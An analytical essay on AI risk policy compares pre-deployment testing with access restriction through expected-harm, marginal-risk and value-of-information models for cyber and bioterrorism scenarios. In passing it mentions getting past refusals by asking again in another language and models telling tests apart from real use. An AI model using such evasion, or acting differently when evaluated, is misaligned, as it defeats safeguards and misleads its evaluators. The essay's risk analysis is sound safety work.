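# Comparing the marginal value of pre-deployment testing and access restriction for AI risk

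## What is being compared and what marginal value means

Pre-deployment testing and access restriction are two of the main ways developers and governments try to limit harm from advanced AI models. Testing means measuring, before release, what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Access restriction means limiting who can use the model, in what form or at what volume. Both compete for money, time and political goodwill with each other and with a third approach, which is to release the model widely and monitor how people use it. A developer whose new model may be dangerous has to choose some mixture of the three.

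In June 2026, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to a small group of partners approved by the US government. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company said Sol did not cross its own risk threshold. OpenAI restricted the model anyway, partly at the government's request and partly, it said, because unforeseen risks remained, especially if people combined Sol with other tools. In August, OpenAI delayed a later model, Astra, after safety tests pointed to critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Whether either decision was worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm it prevented that other measures would not have.

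### The measures

Testing covers three properties. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity test measures what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. For example, evaluators might give an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) a chore in a simulated office and count how often it breaks a rule to finish. A safeguard test measures how well the defences hold under attack. For example, a tester who is refused bomb-making instructions in English might ask again in Swahili. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this trick among the known ways round a model's refusals. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

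Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access ranging from fully closed to fully open. The table below adds trusted access, in which the provider checks a user's identity and purpose before granting access. OpenAI used trusted access to release GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

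| Release condition | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Trusted access | Use the model after vetting | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber |
| Hosted application | Use the model inside one product | Midjourney v7 |
| Public API (a programming interface) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also retrain the model for their own needs | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
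| Open weights | Download the model's parameters, change them and run them anywhere | Meta's Llama 4 |

The rows do not run strictly from less access to more. Axios reported that Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, has a tier that provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, so a vetted user gets more from the model than the public does. Only the bottom row is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw the weights once they are released.

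A safeguard stops a model from giving harmful help to someone who already has access, for example by using a classifier to block a reply that contains working malware. Monitoring means watching use after release to detect harm and respond. For example, a provider might notice an account sending large numbers of scam messages and shut it down. The same classifier can do either job, depending on whether it blocks the reply or alerts a reviewer. Both measures have drawbacks. Axios reported that many cyber defenders have run into high refusal rates because the models' safeguards also block legitimate security work. Both measures are much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot see how the model is then used.

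### Misuse and accidents

In misuse, someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm, choosing the target, tool and timing, and choosing again after a failure. A determined group denied access to one model may turn to a rival model, steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions on the basis that withholding delays only actors who lack another route to a comparable capability. A casual fraudster may have no other route, but a state agency probably does. An underfunded hospital security team may wait longer for a substitute than the agency does.

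In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The amount of harm depends on how often the model fails and how much people rely on it when it does. Tse and colleagues describe a case in which a business fine-tunes an open model on a harmless, commonly used dataset and the retraining weakens the model's safety behaviour.

The difference between accidents and misuse matters particularly for access restriction. Suppose a model fails harmfully once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, causing ten accidents a day. Cutting use to one per cent of that would reduce accidents to one every ten days, provided the remaining uses resemble the ones that stopped. The effect on misuse can't be calculated this way. The same cut might remove nearly all misuse or almost none, depending on whether the serious adversaries still have access and on what those who lose it do instead.

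Keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate exposure either. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic told Axios' reporters that an internal model is not automatically safe, and the reporters linked unreleased models to major incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Bengio and colleagues add a third category, systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, and note that layered safeguards may be less effective against them. Testing a single model and restricting access to it mainly address misuse and accidents.

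### Expected harm and marginal value

Expected harm is the sum, over everything that might happen, of probability times damage, usually for one year:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \, d_i$$

Suppose a model creates a one-in-ten chance each year of a fraud wave costing 50 million dollars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe costing 100 billion. All figures in this example are invented. The expected loss is 5 million dollars a year from fraud and 100 million from the catastrophe. About 95 per cent of the total therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is the harder of the two to estimate. This is a common problem with such calculations.

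The marginal value of a measure *m*, given a set *S* of measures already in place, is the fall in expected harm from adding it, less its cost:

$$MV(m \mid S) = H(S) - H(S + m) - C(m)$$

Every term must be measured in the same unit over the same period. The cost *C* includes staff, computing, delay and the legitimate uses that the measure prevents. If a restriction locks out a thousand criminals and a million paying customers, the calculation should include both effects.

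Because *S* appears in the formula, a measure has no single marginal value. In an invented example, a model's expected harm without any measures is $100 million a year. A content filter and an access restriction each cost $30 million a year, and each halves whatever harm remains when it is added.

- If the developer adds the filter to nothing, harm falls from 100 to 50, and the marginal value is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20 million.
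- If the restriction is already in place, the filter takes harm from 50 to 25, and its marginal value is 50 − 25 − 30 = −5 million.

The filter works equally well in both cases, but the developer should adopt it in only one. The same is true of the restriction if the two measures are swapped. Asking which measure is better doesn't help here, because the developer should adopt either one but not both. Real measures rarely halve harm this neatly. They may catch the same people, or one may work only when the other is present, and such interactions can change the answer substantially.

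Much of the existing evidence on AI safety measures does not measure their marginal value. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 86 per cent agreed that risk assessments before deployment would effectively reduce it, and 62 to 87 per cent agreed about independent audits before deployment. But agreement that a measure reduces risk does not show how much risk it removes, let alone how much is left to remove once other measures are working. The experts also picked their preferred combinations of measures, which is closer to a judgement of marginal value but still does not give amounts.

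### Marginal risk

A related term, marginal risk, applies to models and not to measures. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use it for the extent to which openly released models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. That a model can describe a dangerous pathogen accurately proves little if a library can too. Their framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps, which they work through for sexual imagery of real people made without consent:

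1. Identify the threat, including who the actors are and what resources they have. Here they are individuals and online groups with ordinary computers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of a single Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Online platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates takedowns across them.
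4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and after that a non-expert can run it.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition. The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but acting against the specially tailored versions is.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already in circulation will stay there, whatever safeguards future ones carry.

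Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case but little, at the time, in automated discovery of software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

Their assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024. According to NDTV, OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. That model is closed, but Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so anyone relying on the old assessment would need to redo it.

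The choice of baseline can determine the result. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either the world as it stands or a hypothetical alternative, such as release through an API. They caution against assuming that the closed alternative is safe, since its safeguards fail too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison quantitatively, modelling the steps of a cyberattack when the attacker uses language models and when the attacker does not.

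Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk, it leaves out the opportunity cost of not releasing, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In principle, the marginal value formula fixes the first two omissions by including the forgone benefits in *C*. Commey similarly subtracts harm from a flow of benefits, and finds that each of four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, is best under some set of assumptions.

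Marginal risk is the harm a model's release adds, and marginal value is the net reduction in harm from a measure. The two are easy to confuse, which leads to bad decisions. A measure can have almost no marginal value even when the model's marginal risk is large. For example, monitoring by the developer does little about a dangerous model whose weights are already public. Marginal risk does limit the value of withholding a model completely, which cannot prevent more harm than the release would have added. Trusted access can sometimes exceed that limit, because it lets defenders use the model to reduce harm that would exist without it. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to NDTV, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, has begun releasing fixes.

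The baseline also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk. If each of ten successive releases raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, expected harm ends up 63 per cent higher, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

### Information and exposure

Testing and access restriction reduce harm in different ways, and a direct comparison has to account for this. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can use a dangerous model, or requires them to use it through a monitored service, which changes expected harm whether or not anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Analysts can express this effect as an exposure factor, the AI-enabled harm under one release condition divided by the harm under a public API. Testing gives the developer information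 but does not change how dangerous the model is, so it reduces expected harm only if someone acts differently because of the result.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". It catalogs 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents, and testing and auditing account for 127 of them, more than any other kind. The paper lists staged deployment, a form of access restriction, among the kinds that the documents seldom mention. Under its definition, however, a test strictly counts as a mitigation only together with the decision that follows it. Uuk and colleagues include this link in their description of pre-deployment assessments, which are supposed to inform deployment decisions.

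So a test that would lead to the same release whatever it found has a negative marginal value, equal to the money and time spent on it, however accurate it is. The Astra test clearly affected a decision, since OpenAI delayed the model. The Sol case is less clear. If the government would have insisted on a restricted release regardless of the findings, the tests were useful only if they changed other choices, such as which safeguards to strengthen. A good result can be worth as much as a bad one, because it lets a developer release a harmless model widely instead of restricting it needlessly. Estimating a test's marginal value requires a value of information calculation, which compares choosing after seeing the result with choosing before.

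Testing and access restriction partly overlap. Running a dangerous model to test it creates exposure, and Business Today reported that researchers warn even internal testing carries risks. Restricting access can also produce information. In a staged release, the developer starts with few users and widens access as monitoring builds confidence, so the early stages serve partly as a test under real conditions. Developers lose this option once they release a model's weights openly. They can still withdraw a hosted model if they learn something alarming about it, but with open weights, only what they learn before release can change who gets the model.

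## Estimating the harm to expect without the intervention

Any estimate of a measure's marginal value starts from *H(S)*, the harm to expect before a developer adds the measure. With no other measures in place, *H(S)* is the harm people would do with free use of the model. To estimate it, analysts usually start with the baseline, here the harm people would do without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds to it. That increase is the model's marginal risk. A restriction that halves this risk prevents a thousand times more harm if the risk is $10 billion a year than if it is $10 million.

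*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides risk estimation into six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate those factors without AI, pick indicators of what an AI model can do, ask experts how a given indicator score would change each factor, and combine the answers into a total. A team mostly from SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, developed the method and applied it to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built this way, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

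### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. The team dropped unrealistic ones (hobbyists don't break into well-guarded defence networks), near-duplicates, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. Each remaining scenario becomes a product of four factors:

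$$H = N \times a \times p \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of actors, *a* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage per success. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 groups each attack small firms with ransomware 200 times a year, that 5 per cent of attempts succeed and that each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm is then $100 million a year.

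Keeping actors and attempts separate helps because AI may bring in people who could not have attacked before or let existing attackers work faster. Because the factors multiply, expected harm would slightly more than double if AI raised each of the four by just 20 per cent (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The team took its baseline figures from security companies, government agencies, police reports and case studies. Much of this data is two or three years old, which is an advantage here because attackers made little use of AI then. The bigger problem is that attackers and victims publish little about failed attacks, and calculating a success rate requires counting them.

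A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test the review process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring because it shows that one reviewer could spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the genuine figures are right.

### The arithmetic of an attack chain

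Most of the detail in these models sits inside *p*, because an attack is a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. When every step must succeed, the probabilities multiply:

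$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Each probability has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps worked. A burglar who has picked the lock on the front door is probably good with locks, and so is more likely than a random burglar to get through the study door.

Sometimes the attacker can try several routes and needs only one of them to work. The attempt then fails only if every route fails:

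$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)$$

This formula assumes the routes fail independently. In practice, a firm that trains its staff to spot phishing probably also patches its servers, so the formula tends to overstate the attacker's chances. If the attacker can try only one route, because trying a second would risk exposure, the overall chance of success is the average of the routes' success rates, weighted by how often attackers choose each one.

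In an invented example, a ransomware group can get into a firm by phishing, which works 20 per cent of the time, or through an unpatched server, which works 30 per cent. Once inside, it must gain administrator rights (50 per cent), spread to other machines (60 per cent) and encrypt the files (80 per cent).

- The chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44.
- The chance that the whole attack works is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.106.
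- With five groups, 100 attempts each a year and $200,000 of damage per success, expected harm is about $10.6 million a year.

Suppose an AI model doubles the success rate of phishing to 40 per cent. The chance of getting in rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and the chance that the whole attack works rises to 0.139. That is an increase of only 32 per cent, because the group already had another way in. Doubling the chance of gaining administrator rights would have doubled the chance of the whole attack working, because the group cannot avoid that step. So a test showing that a model doubles attackers' success rate at some task is of little use for estimating harm until someone works out where the task sits in the chain.

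If the AI also lets each group make 150 attempts a year, expected harm reaches $20.9 million. The marginal risk is then $10.3 million a year.

Long chains also magnify mistakes. An analyst who overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10 per cent ends up with an overall probability 2.6 times the correct value.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

Analysts can't observe how much a new model would help criminals before criminals have it, so they need indirect evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* considers red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. Both are informative but expensive, and their results go out of date with each new model. Incident reports are still too scarce. That leaves benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that evaluators can run cheaply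 on any model.

Murray and colleagues chose two of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system or crack a code, ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password, so for those steps the experts had to guess how persuasive a model would be from its technical skill.

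The team then turned scores into changed factors through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data is missing. They used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each factor, an expert considers benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert estimates what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, where "reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking people to state their own confidence in a range tends to reduce overconfidence, compared with asking them for a 90 per cent range. The experts then meet to discuss their reasoning and revise their answers privately, and the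 analysts combine the revised answers.

This takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part considered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, giving four numbers and a written rationale for each. To reduce the load, the team left out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. Even so, the scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

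Experts disagreed much more about quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Some sensibly gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others hardly did so at all. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

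For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and had one human expert review the results. On the small-firm scenario, where both sets of estimates exist, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and always within 15 per cent. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Three quantities are multiplied together, so if all three were 70 per cent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were in some cases more than ten times the language model's, and nobody knows which are closer to the truth.

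### Combining the estimates

Multiplying everyone's best guesses together would give the wrong total. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and when a quantity might turn out to be very large, its average is well above its most likely value. For quantities without a natural ceiling, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

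where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible ones. If an attacker most likely makes 100 attempts a year but could make anywhere from 50 to 800, the mean is 208, about twice the best guess.

The team therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total annual harm. Using one expert per run keeps a generally pessimistic expert's answers together. Many runs produce a distribution of annual harm, which gives a developer both the average and the chance that damage exceeds a billion dollars.

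Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was that of the best systems available in October 2025, which solved 55 per cent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench tasks. The second was that of a hypothetical model that solves every task in both benchmarks.

| Attacker tier | Attack | Change in expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 |
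|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | Breaking in to sell the access to others | Rise |
| OC3 | Denial of service (flooding a site with traffic) | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rise |
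| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage | Fall |

The tiers follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states). The increases in expected harm showed no steady trend across the tiers, so the models do not support the common assumption that AI mainly helps the unskilled. No single factor drove the increases, and the number of attempts per actor was never the biggest contributor. Expected harm rose significantly again when the AI could solve every benchmark task, and so did the uncertainty.

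Seven rises out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, and all but one of the results rest on the language model's estimates. The two falls are doubtful as well. The language model's rationales were that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even if nobody believes that AI reduces attacks. For example, replacing the range of 50 to 800 attempts above with 80 to 120, while keeping the best guess at 100, would lower the mean from 208 to 100.

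Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, with no working safeguards. That assumption is still the right one for comparing measures, because it describes the situation before any intervention. They also hold defences fixed.

### The size of cybercrime as a whole

Scenarios cover only the attacks that someone chose to model, so it helps to compare them with an estimate of total harm. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

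Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The paper, written for the policy research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 of them. It rejects the highest figure from a set of RAND models, $22.5 trillion, or roughly 22 per cent of the world's economic output, as an estimate of actual losses. Police complaints understate losses because many victims never complain. Victims in the United States reported just over $16 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, according to *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute.

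Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys that ask a random sample of people or firms what they lost. Their total has three parts.

Businesses account for about $200 billion. In a British government survey of 2,180 firms, 43 per cent had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16 per cent suffered some real harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, that is about $726 each. The authors multiply by 3 to cover the year's other incidents, by 1.4 million British employers, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to get from Britain to the world:

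$$726 \times 3 \times 1.4\ \text{million} \times 1.8 \times 32 \approx 176\ \text{billion dollars}$$

The multiplier of 3 is a judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the worst incident were the only one with a cost, the estimate would be $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a typical affected firm experiences were as bad as the worst, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The paper suggests the true figure is nearer the low end, because the worst incident probably accounts for much of the year's damage.

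Individuals lose another $200 billion or so. A survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 found average losses of $49 per person from six kinds of cybercrime. The paper adjusts this for inflation, scales it up on the assumption that the six kinds make up 30 per cent of cybercrime against individuals, and extends it to the United States and the world, which gives about $207 billion. But the paper also reports that by 2024 the share had dropped to 14 per cent as investment and cryptocurrency fraud grew. Using that share gives $444 billion, very close to an industry estimate, cited by UNICRI, that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. The higher figure would raise the overall total to around $740 billion, which is still inside the paper's interval.

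The last $100 billion is spending on prevention. Firms spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, but half of that is assumed to go on responding to incidents, which is already counted. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and the distress of victims.

With a baseline this large, a small percentage increase is a lot of money. If AI raised cybercrime by 20 per cent, it would add $100 billion a year in damage, an amount that some developers' safety frameworks have treated as catastrophic. An increase of 2 per cent would add $10 billion. Neither increase would show up in the statistics, because the uncertainty about the total is much larger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes checking predictions against yearly harm data. That could expose a model that wrongly predicts a tenfold rise, but not one that is wrong about a 20 per cent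 rise. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware or changes in whom fraud operations hire.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to connect the $500 billion total to individual scenarios by dividing it among ten kinds of attack, across attacker tiers labelled AT1 to AT5. For email fraud and social engineering by AT2 attackers, it multiplies 2 million attempts by a 17 per cent success rate and $250,000 per success to get $85 billion. These are the paper's own illustrative values, and they look high because they imply 340,000 successful frauds of that size a year. But because the paper sets the numbers out row by row, an insurer with claims data could show that a particular row is wrong.

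### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies similar reasoning to a much rarer event, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Suppose a randomised trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The model estimates how much more likely an epidemic would then be.

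The expected harm depends on six inputs, which Righetti estimates separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else in the relevant population.

| Input | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
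| Share whom the authorities would catch or stop | Between a third and two thirds | Same |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (range 10–40%) | Same |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (range 0.1–10 million) | Same |

In Righetti's simulations, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The probability rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and would reach 50,000 if AI also helped people to identify dangerous viruses.

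Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median estimate was that AI raises the annual probability from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. People attribute these lower figures to Righetti because GovAI's online summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents them as the author's conclusion. The difference between the two sets of estimates is trivial compared with the uncertainty. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the probability with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI.

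The central figures for deaths may also be too low for a calculation of expected harm. Multiplying a 1.0 per cent chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000 a year, not 14,000. The marginal value formula needs the average of the simulated results, but Righetti reports the median, which is lower than the average when a few simulations are extremely bad.

The estimate also needs a common unit. Righetti equates 12,000 extra deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. The online summary equates about 10,000 deaths with $120 billion, or $12 million per death. Comparing a biological risk with a cyber risk requires choosing a value per death, and the higher figure gives deaths 50% more weight relative to financial losses than the lower one does.

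### Why the biological estimates rest on less

A capability test can inform only some of Righetti's inputs. A trial could measure how many graduates manage to synthesise a virus with AI's help, and a panel can judge attack plans. Trials can't measure how many people per million would try to start an epidemic, or how often an attempt would cause a virus to spread, so for these inputs Righetti draws on case studies of past bioterrorism, comparisons with other kinds of rare event, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Estimates of intent are especially hard to make because they are fractions of a person per million, so a handful of additional plotters worldwide would change them substantially.

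Cybercrime is frequent enough for analysts to count. Lukosiute and colleagues could use surveys of thousands of firms and individuals, and one study of AI-assisted hacking drew on more than 12,000 incidents. Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the absence of attacks is also evidence, because it sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is loose. The chance of fifty years without an epidemic of this kind would be 93 per cent if the annual probability were 0.15 per cent, and still 61 per cent if it were 1.0 per cent. Such a record would therefore barely help analysts distinguish between Righetti's two scenarios.

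Expert judgement has to fill the gap, but it is not very consistent. Righetti notes that researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

Surveys of ordinary fraud and ransomware also provide almost no evidence about how likely a rare, catastrophic cyberattack is. For example, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection is about whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, some ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

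## Estimating what a pre-deployment test is worth

An estimate of expected harm shows how much is at stake. A pre-deployment test adds evidence about whether the particular model about to be released is dangerous, and a value of information calculation quantifies how much that evidence improves the developer's decision.

### The value of information

Without the test, the developer takes the option with the lowest expected loss. With it, the developer sees the result first and takes the best option given that result. Averaging over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the expected loss with the test. The value of the test is the difference between the two losses, minus what the test costs:

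$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)\mid x]\Big] - C_T$$

Here *a* is the action, *θ* the truth about the model, *x* the test result and *C_T* the cost of the test, including delay and any harm done during testing. The loss *L* includes the benefits people forgo when a developer restricts a harmless model. The expression is the marginal value formula with a test as the measure.

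Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same definition to a company that checks and repairs an AI agent. They prove that evaluation has no value if the company can't make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, so the company loses what it spent on evaluating. Likewise, a pre-deployment test has no value if it can't change the release.

Before costs are subtracted, the value of information can't be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that a decision-maker can always ignore the signal and do what they would have done anyway. This holds only if the decision-maker knows how reliable the signal is, which is a big assumption for tests of AI models.

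### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test correctly flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. These numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would flag 160 of the dangerous ones and 80 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

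$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{160}{240} \approx 67\%$$

The other 760 models would pass, and 40 of them (5.3 per cent) would be dangerous. So a positive result raises the probability of danger from 20 to 67 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 5.3 per cent. A third of the alarms are false, even though the test flags only one harmless model in ten, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones four to one.

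Whether the developer should act on these probabilities depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model widely does damage *D*, and that restricting access prevents all of that damage but forgoes benefits worth *C*, whether or not the model is dangerous. (Real restrictions don't prevent all of the damage.) Restricting access is then better whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above *C/D*.

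| Cost of restricting, as a share of the damage | Best choice without the test | Best choice after a positive result | Best choice after a negative result | Gain from the test, as a share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | 0 |
| 10% | Restrict | Restrict | Release | 3.6% |
| 20% | Either | Restrict | Release | 11.2% |
| 40% | Release | Restrict | Release | 6.4% |
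| 70% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |

The gains are shown before subtracting the cost of the test. They are largest when the developer would otherwise be undecided, and they fall to zero at both ends of the table.

In the top row, the possible damage is so large compared with the cost of restriction that a 5.3 per cent chance of danger is still too high, and the developer should restrict access even after a clean result. In this example, a clean result would justify a wide release only if the test's sensitivity were above about 89 per cent. The required sensitivity rises with the stakes, which makes it harder to use tests to clear models that might cause a catastrophe.

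### Decisions other than release

A test that can't affect the release may still affect something else, such as repairs to the model. Zhang and Esposito describe a team that knows of two possible faults but has time to fix only one. Learning which fault is worse is worth the difference between them. If fixing both took no extra time or money, the finding would be worthless, because the team would fix both anyway.

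A test can also warn defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. A hospital can act on this advice without Anthropic's cooperation. But it needs to hear about the result, so a confidential test loses much of this value.

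Test results can also help developers set safeguards. If a model is good at writing exploits but poor at biology, the developer can filter cyber requests strictly without restricting biologists. Red-teaming separately tests whether people can get around the filter.

An analyst can include these uses in the formula by letting *a* stand for the whole package of choices instead of just the release. Valuing each use separately and adding the results would usually overstate the total. For example, persuading a hospital to patch its servers prevents less harm if the developer also withholds the model from people who would attack those servers.

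### What a cyber range measures

The worked example assumed a sensitivity of 80 per cent. Nobody can measure sensitivity directly for a real test, because that would take a large collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Evaluators have to estimate it from how the test works.

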